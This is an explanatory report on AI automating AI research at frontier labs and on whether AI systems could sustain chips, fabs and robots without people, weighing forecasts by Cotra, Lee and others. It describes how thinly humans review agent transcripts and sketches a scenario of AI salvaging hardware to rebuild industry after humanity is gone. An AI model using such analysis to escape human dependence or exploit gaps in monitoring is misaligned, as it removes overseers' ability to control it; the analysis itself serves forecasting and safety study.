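| Supplying feedback data | Rates many of the answers | Write expert examples and grading rules |

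The broadest measure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, and means that AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. The scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part in a task, to level 5, where it needs no person.

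According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development"), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages in July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI was doing. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

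So the 26% is largely Claude's rating of its own part in the work. People also have to supervise those tasks, so the company could not manage with 26% fewer researchers. People don't do the other 74% alone, either. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that none of it was fully autonomous.

### Choosing goals and proposing experiments

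OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

People outside these companies divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew their field well.

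Agents have done best at designing experiments when someone had already chosen the problem and the scoring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap.

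Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings, closed 97%. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem, though they could work in parallel. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules that let the agents tell good results from bad ones.

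Most research comes with less guidance. Anthropic therefore reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed several models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time for the November 2025 model and 64% of the time for the April 2026 model.

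Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone astray, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than a researcher. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. At those two rates, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher had gone astray in over two thirds of all moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the different models were tested on the same moments.

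OpenAI interviewed its researchers for a second report in November, and they described a similar change. The Rundown AI reports that they said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first phase of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

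### Writing code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their value. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much more they produced with the company's best model than they would have without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, which Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

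Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic four years of wages.

OpenAI's November report, which has the same main title as its September report, estimates how often agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

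| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and may have become better at choosing. OpenAI cautions that the increase doesn't measure changes in the agents' ability alone.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A person can often help agents complete the tasks they can't finish alone. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

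The amount of work agents do is growing faster than their success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. By October, agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. The Rundown AI points out that running time measures activity, not the quality of the results.

### Watching the training runs

A big training run needs someone to notice when it slows down, crashes or stops learning. Software handles familiar hardware faults, such as a failed server, by restarting the job, and AI agents are now taking over some of the less familiar problems.

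At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. People still decide what to do about a run that works but gives disappointing results, because that depends on what the company wants from the model.

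### The queue for review

A company normally has a second engineer read new code before merging it. This engineer looks for mistakes and learns how the code works, which helps when it breaks later. Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck there because agents made code much faster to write.

The same thing happened at companies that don't build AI models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms, using records of 300 million events such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. It compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that adopted it later or not at all.

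Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of completed tasks rose so little that the increase could have been chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks were getting bigger. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Any fall in overall employment was no more than 2.9%.

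The records end in March 2026, and a firm counted as an adopter even if only some of its engineers used agents, so the measured effect could be smaller than the effect at an AI company today. Still, 30% more code with little or no more finished software is a good reason not to measure progress by lines of code.

AI can also do some of the reviewing. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran this check on old code and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, though experienced engineers had missed all of them.

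Someone also has to check what the agents do. About 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, far too many for people to watch. Software screens every action before an agent takes it. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, IT之家 reports, of which about 50 go to a person. AI therefore chooses the roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts that people read.

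### Judging what the results mean

Agents can produce results much faster than they can tell which ones matter. Anthropic thinks people have an advantage, for now, in research judgment, by which it means deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its staff have gotten far more new ideas, tools and simulations from working with the models than they have time to pursue, so someone has to sort through them.

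Checking a large batch of AI results can also take a lot of work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. More corrections followed later that month.

Mathematical work is relatively easy to check when it is written as a formal proof, because software can verify each line. Finding out whether a change that helped a small model will also help a large one is harder, because the only sure test is an expensive training run.

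Anthropic thinks models may eventually acquire judgment, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Its evidence includes the 129 moments and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model assessed the results in both cases. Progress in choosing the next debugging step may also not carry over to research proposals, because a debugging step soon turns out to be right or wrong, while it may take years to learn whether a proposal was good.

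In OpenAI's November interviews, researchers still criticized their agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", output that looks finished but isn't worth much. A researcher running four agents may have to read four long reports to find the one useful result.

### The people behind the training data

Models also learn from people outside research teams. In the classic method, a person picks the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the company then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for the version it described in 2022, but the industry later hired many thousands.

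AI has since taken over much of the simple rating. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles instead of rating each answer, and a model uses those principles to compare answers. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right. People still have to write the problems and decide what counts as a good answer when software can't check it.

The human work of training AI has shifted toward experts, because a rater who knows less than the model can't teach it much. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 people who labeled data, roughly a third of that team, and said it would expand its group of specialist tutors tenfold. In October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. In January 2026, according to Wired, OpenAI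 was asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs so that it could compare its agents with people.

Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 of them. It paid them over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. At that rate, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours, or 2,200 people working eight hours each, so most of the 30,000 must have worked only occasionally.

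A company that wants to train a model to have better research judgment needs experienced researchers, whose time is already scarce. It will have to pay for a lot of that time or find a way to do without it.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. Amdahl's law also applies to a company in which AI speeds up some of the work:

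speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI does 80% of the work 50 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 20 days for the part people still do and 80/50 = 1.6 days for the rest. The total is 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speedup could never exceed 5.

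| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

In the 80% example, people do a fifth of the original work, but their part takes up 93% of the remaining time. A company would gain more from halving those 20 days than from making the agents any faster. This is one reason the people at a bottleneck become more valuable, as in O-ring automation.

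Anthropic's figure of 80% covers only code, so p, which covers all the work, can be much lower. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest reading, planning, discussing and waiting for results. If AI takes over 80% of the coding, that is 24% of the week. If AI does that part 50 times faster, the researcher's work as a whole goes 1.3 times faster.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's merged code, but that it did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

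The eightfold increase in code is harder to explain. Thomas Kwa of METR, where Cotra works, has modeled what it might mean for the speed of research. He points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If other work used to take half the time, the limit is double. An engineer who merges eight times as much code must either have spent nearly all day coding before or now be writing less necessary code. The 800 fixes in April suggest that less necessary code is at least part of the explanation.

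METR also tried to measure the speedup from outside, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

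Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August estimate and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore only narrowly accurate.

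Amdahl's law is limited as a forecast because it assumes that the work stays the same. A company might skip a human review, accept more mistakes, or run a hundred cheap experiments instead of asking a good researcher to pick one. Each of these reduces the part of the work that has to wait for people. Computing power could then become the bottleneck, since even a very good agent has to wait for a model to train. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

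### If the agents or the researchers left

These figures allow a rough removal test for AI research. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organization what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In their judgment, then, losing the agents would hurt about as much as losing two colleagues in five. Losing all the colleagues would presumably hurt more, so by Cotra's definition the agents have not reached parity. (The question was hypothetical, and a team would probably part with its least productive members first.)

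METR's estimate gives a similar number. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would fall from 2 to 1.2 times its earlier level, a loss of 40%. The exact match is a coincidence, since OpenAI's number is about people and METR's is about progress on benchmarks.

The loss may grow as people get out of practice. One Anthropic employee wrote, "it's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself." Another said that on days when everything breaks, they realize how little they understand of their own recent work. The power plant operators Bainbridge wrote about had the same problem.

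The other half of the test removes the people and leaves the agents, assuming the servers keep running. Most of the work might continue for a night or a weekend, as it does in a lights-out factory with enough metal to cut. Cotra thinks research agents left alone would stall within weeks. If that is right, close to 100% of the work would be lost without people over any longer period, and AI research hasn't reached adequacy.

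OpenAI's success rates are one reason to expect this. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, each of which would take a person two to four hours, and an agent finishes each without help 46% of the time. Its chance of finishing all ten is 0.46^10, or about 0.04%. Research projects are much longer, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything that follows.

But an agent that fails can try again. With five independent attempts at each task, its chance of finishing any one task rises to 95%, and of finishing all ten to about 62%. More attempts would raise both chances further. This works only if the agent can tell which attempt succeeded and doesn't make the same mistake every time. Neither is safe to assume while the researchers who use these agents still criticize their judgment.

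There is a good case that agents would keep going where success is easy to measure. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to speed it up. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 another model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic argues that AI research has only occasionally depended on brilliant new ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at much of that, and they could make up for some of their poor judgment by trying more things.

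Adequacy is also a low threshold, since the agents would only have to produce some lasting improvement, not match Anthropic's pace. METR's interviews give some support to both sides. According to Globaia's summary, AI mostly speeds up research by helping people, and it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But researchers told METR they see "signs of life".

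On this evidence, agents with a fixed goal and an automatic score would probably keep making small improvements for more than a few weeks, as long as nothing broke that they couldn't repair. They would be much more likely to stall if they had to choose their own goals, because they couldn't reliably tell when they were working on the wrong thing. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but still plans for it to work under human supervision.

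## Whether AI systems could keep themselves running without people

AI agents that could do all their own research would still run on chips that wear out. To last without people, they would need machines to make new chips, and ways to repair and replace those machines.

### Machines that make machines

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He wrote that machines already helped to make other machines, but that they still seemed far from mating as animals do.

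In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler argued that machines can have a reproductive system even if they need people's help to reproduce. Red clover has one, although it sets seed only if a bumblebee carries its pollen. A scholar in the novel also considers the half of Cotra's removal test in which the machines are taken away. He reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their machines, down to knives and clothing, and all knowledge of mechanics.

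In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself without any bees. His design had four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller

The constructor follows the description to build a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the machine uses the description both as instructions and as something to copy, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another one, and so on forever. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways.

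Von Neumann showed that self-copying machines are logically possible, but he left out most of the industry they would need. His first imaginary machine floated among an unlimited supply of finished parts, so it never had to mine or refine anything.

A 1980 NASA summer study outlined a factory on the Moon that would run on sunlight and build copies of itself from lunar soil, starting from about 100 tons of robots and equipment. The engineers considered bringing the parts that were hardest to make, such as computer chips, from Earth. NASA never built the factory. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) revives the idea with AI in charge and estimates that even a favorable version would take from several decades to a century. In that scenario, the main obstacles are making reliable robots and gradually replacing high-precision supplies from Earth, rather than finding raw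 materials.

### The last ten tons

A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply itself. A 1,000-ton factory that can make 99% of itself by weight still needs 10 tons from outside for every copy. With 100 tons of those supplies in storage, it can make only ten copies, however good it is at making the rest.

Weight is also a poor measure of how hard parts are to make. The 990 tons might be mostly steel frames, pipes and motors, and the 10 tons might be chips, sensors and precision bearings. To make its own chips, the factory would need a fab and everything that thousands of suppliers provide to a fab. Going from 99% to 100% could therefore take more equipment than the first 99% did.

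AI systems could more easily keep themselves running without people if their factories made larger, slower chips, which could be made with older and simpler equipment. Such chips might be good enough for a machine economy with no competitors. Nobody has shown how small and simple a complete self-sustaining system could be.

### How quickly the chips would run out

The least a population of AI systems has to do is replace its chips as fast as they fail:

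dN/dt = (b − 1/L)N

N is the number of working chips and L is their average life in years. The replacement rate b is the number of new chips added each year as a share of N. If chips last five years on average, a fifth of them fail each year, so b has to be at least 0.2 to keep N from falling. The table shows N as a share of its starting value at different replacement rates, with L = 5.

| Chips replaced each year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
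|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| 10% | 61% | 37% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 165% | 272% |

These numbers are for chips that fail at random at a steady rate. If they all wore out at the same age, nearly all would still work in year four and almost none in year six.

The life of a chip is uncertain too. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. If the average is seven years, 14% of the chips have to be replaced each year. Owners often retire chips that still work, so careful use might make the average life much longer. If it were 20 years, replacing 5% a year would be enough, and with no replacements 61% of the chips would still be running after a decade.

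Transformers, cooling pumps and repair robots have to meet the same condition, and the system stops when any essential item runs out.

The equation treats b as a fixed number, but the industry that makes chips also needs working computers. jmkorhonen, in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, offers a small online model of this circle:

dM/dt = rM·C·S·(1 − M) − δM·M

dC/dt = rC·(S − C)

M is machine-run industry, C is working computing power, and S is the support that human and machine industry together provide. The constants rM and rC set the speed of growth, and δM is the rate at which machine industry wears out. Computing power moves toward the level industry can support. If human industry collapses while M is still small, S falls, and then C falls too. Growth in M depends on C times S, so if both halve, the growth term drops to a quarter of its former size.

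Depending on the settings, the model ends with human industry still in place, with a mixture, with a collapse of both, or with machine industry that supports itself. The settings are only illustrations, so the model doesn't show which outcome is likely. It does show that the order of events matters, because machine industry has to be nearly complete before human industry disappears.

### Ten years or fifty

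In January 2026, Cotra updated this old idea by defining self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. At first they might only make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to expand all the production they depend on, from quartz mines to power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says AI clearly can't do this today.

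The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might know how to repair a power station and still lose power because nobody had built the repair robots. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten (by early 2036).

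Her forecast depends on research being automated. In April she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI research could reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn mining, electrical work and chipmaking from far less data than current systems need. The remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and deploying AI widely enough.

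In a debate with Cotra about the forecast in the magazine Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee has covered self-driving vehicles for years and has seen good prototypes spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's wheeled lunch-delivery robots work well at George Mason University. The company has grown since then, but its robots are still far from ubiquitous. Lee suspects that repairs, tasks that still needed people, and thin profits held them back more than any missing invention.

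It is a useful warning, but a lunch delivery earns very little. A robot that kept an AI chip fab running would earn far more, so companies would have a stronger reason to solve its problems.

Other forecasts vary just as much, partly because they are about different events. Superintelligent software could arrive years before the machinery needed to keep it running. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

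In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts and a lasting energy supply, and asked several language models to rate how hard each one was, with and without human help. The ratings suggested that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century with the technology of the time, and less with human help. These ratings are weak evidence for a date because they rest on the general knowledge of 2024 chatbots, but the list gives a reasonable idea of how much the task involves.

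None of these forecasts is based on a detailed engineering plan. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but very little about how difficult it would be for AI to build particular technologies. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and then estimating the time and resources needed to build that technology. It could think of only one public example of this approach, a study of solar power by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

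### Hands and repairs

Lee doubts that present humanoid robots have good enough bodies. Robots can dance, which is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes fine control and a good sense of touch. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars, whose vision is worse than a person's.

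Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives good evidence for this. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have done surgery and built underwater structures by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do a job with a crude mechanical hand, a similar hand does not prevent a robot from doing it.

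That covers many jobs, though perhaps not every repair inside a crowded server or a lithography machine. Lee partly agrees, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, even if someone had to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

His concern about reliability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries. A robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and go back to the factory with a worn elbow motor after a week. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. It does $5,040 worth of work a week. If it then needs a $3,000 repair every week, it takes 15 weeks to pay for itself, and if the weekly repair costs more than $5,040, it never does.

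Without people, robots would have to repair each other, and the main limit would be their own time. Suppose each robot breaks down after 168 hours (one week) of continuous work, and another robot needs 17 hours to fix it. Repairs then take up about a tenth of all the robots' working time. If each repair takes 168 hours, the robots spend all their time repairing each other and have none left for chips or power plants. Manufacturers publish too little data on breakdowns to show where today's humanoid robots fall between these two cases.

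### Know-how in the fabs

Lee also imagines every employee of the chip industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting keeps a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI Impacts also notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organizations have had trouble copying it.

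Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work is profitable. She adds that AI may also become good enough at learning to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wondered how large the profit would be, since a fab might not run much faster without its workers. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from having more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people is one of the things slowing new fabs. Her reply is convincing for fabs, but less so for obscure suppliers further up the chain, where the same know-how exists but the reward for automating it is smaller.

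ASML's effort to recover lost know-how about its old lithography machines is a small test of the second answer. It shows that people can sometimes rebuild unwritten knowledge, though ASML's other experts were still there to help.

Trial and error in a fab is slow because each attempt may have to wait for a finished wafer. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) puts the time to make a chip at three months. If restarting a fab took ten rounds of that length in sequence, it would take two and a half years. If chips lasted five years on average and none were replaced, 61% would still be working by then. Forty rounds would take ten years and leave 14% working. AI systems could shorten this by testing single steps and running many experiments in parallel, as engineers already do. It is unknown how many rounds they would still need, and that number would determine whether the result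 was an interruption or a collapse.

For this reason, AI Impacts considers it a gamble for an AI system to rely on untested self-sufficiency. The system could have read everything ever written about chipmaking and still not know whether it could run a chip factory until it had run one.

### The last one percent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. For example, someone would still unload a self-driving truck. This remaining work is spread across the world, so if AI's supply chain needs something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine.

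Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of the remaining physical tasks at about the same time. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs. Language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing more or less together, because companies had trained them on a very broad mixture of text. She thinks broad training in physical work will have a similar effect.

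Binder argues that an automated economy would hardly be slowed by a few tasks that still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If people had to do only 1% of tasks, which is Lee's figure, production could grow a hundredfold.

That strongly supports the claim that such an economy could grow fast, but not that it would be self-sufficient. If the remaining task is essential, output falls to zero when the people leave, however much it has grown. An economy could become 20 times larger and still not reach adequacy. Binder adds that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

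A company might know how to replace its last technician and still not do it, because the final step of automation can cost more than the wages it saves, as it can in factory inspection. Since Cotra's definition counts only what people have installed, that would delay her date even if she is right about what AI can do. Her best reply is that thousands of workplaces could share the cost of one general-purpose robot program.

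Lee and Cotra would watch for different signs. Lee regards humanoid robots as the early warning. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids are put to work, he will conclude that people are still filling the gaps in automation. Cotra would count any machine that takes over another part of the stack as a sign.

### How fast robots could multiply

By Cotra's estimate, manufacturers produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If production quadrupled every year, as shipments did in 2026, it would pass 100 million in the eighth. (Both figures ignore robots that wear out.)

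Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. His estimate of the speed of growth is fairly close to Cotra's. They disagree more about when that growth could start. Lee wants to see a robot with roughly human abilities and durability first, whereas Cotra thinks better software might make existing robot bodies useful.

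Binder calculated how fast a whole economy of machines could grow, using a method that goes back to von Neumann. The calculation uses US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. Assuming robots do all the work and the economy reinvests nearly everything it makes, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows more slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be no use without workers to staff them.

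Growth would be slower starting from the present economy. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because there are so few robots and so few of the machine tools that make them. All of this assumes AI that can do every job a person can, which is much of what Cotra and Lee are arguing about. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it thinks Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

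Energy also limits how fast an economy can grow. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to produce the energy used to build it, so an economy that runs on such panels can't double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Geohot, whose company makes a device about as complex as a phone, is dismissive of calculations like these. He points out that suppliers ship the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and a boat from China takes three weeks however clever the buyer is. One three-week delay hardly matters to an economy that doubles once a year, but a new factory may hit dozens of such problems one after another before it works, and Binder's tables describe factories that already work.

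Cotra sees another possible route, in which very advanced AI skips most of this machinery and designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee replies that engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways but still can't build a bird. He thinks such machines could take decades to develop, even with very capable AI. Cotra admits it is hard to put a low limit on the probability of this route, and neither has a design from which to estimate a date.

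### How many people it takes

A stack that still needed a few people would not meet Cotra's definition, but it would be very different from today's. She therefore proposes a weaker milestone based on the number of people needed to sustain an AI population. These people might be unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and following an AI system's instructions.

Lee agreed that this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people were willing to live that way. Cotra thought thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions of people was more likely, because so many jobs in scattered places need someone on site.

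For the present, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed. The number depends heavily on whom one includes. TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and SK Hynix employ about 200,000 people between them. Suppose that the whole stack, from mines to data centers, directly needs 2 million. If each of them depends on nine others for food, housing, schools and medical care, the total is 20 million. On that way of counting, replacing one technician with a robot removes ten people from the total, because a robot doesn't need a school. (The 2 million and the nine are invented, since nobody has counted.)

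Getting from 20 million people to 1,000 would take a little more than 14 halvings. That would take about 14 years at one halving a year, or about 50 years at one every three and a half years. A modest difference in the pace of automation is therefore enough to separate a forecast like Cotra's from one like Lee's.

Cotra wanted someone to record what people and machines do at each stage of the stack, and to repeat the survey every few years. Two later projects have mapped parts of it. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* is an interactive map of 109 stages across 15 countries, with 213 links between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. One chain leads from Brazilian sugarcane to an insulating film inside Nvidia's GPUs, which suggests that a list of essential workers could easily leave somebody out.

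Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and describes each country's place in it. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four activities, so counting employees by company headquarters would put many of them in the wrong country.

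Both projects are organized by stage and place, so they don't provide Cotra's number. But they make the count more practical, because a researcher could now go through the stages and ask how many people work at each one and how long it could run without them.

### Salvaged chips and solar panels

Another argument is that AI could survive without taking over existing industry. Suppose everyone died, but one AI system as capable as a brilliant scientist was still running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. The robots could take another chip and panel from a nearby house to run a second such system, and build a third robot from spare parts. Data centers would hold many more chips that nobody else was using.

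The growing population could then slowly rebuild a simpler form of chipmaking. A beam of electrons can draw very fine patterns on silicon with far simpler equipment than ASML's lithography machines. This method is much too slow for a business, but AI systems with no customers could fill warehouses with such machines and accept the slow production.

Skeptics reply that the salvaged equipment would decay too fast without the industry that supports it. The grid would fail within days or weeks, and most data centers would lose power. The robots' motors, bearings and batteries would wear out, and nobody would be making new ones. On this view the machines would be useless within weeks or months, long before they could restart a supply chain.

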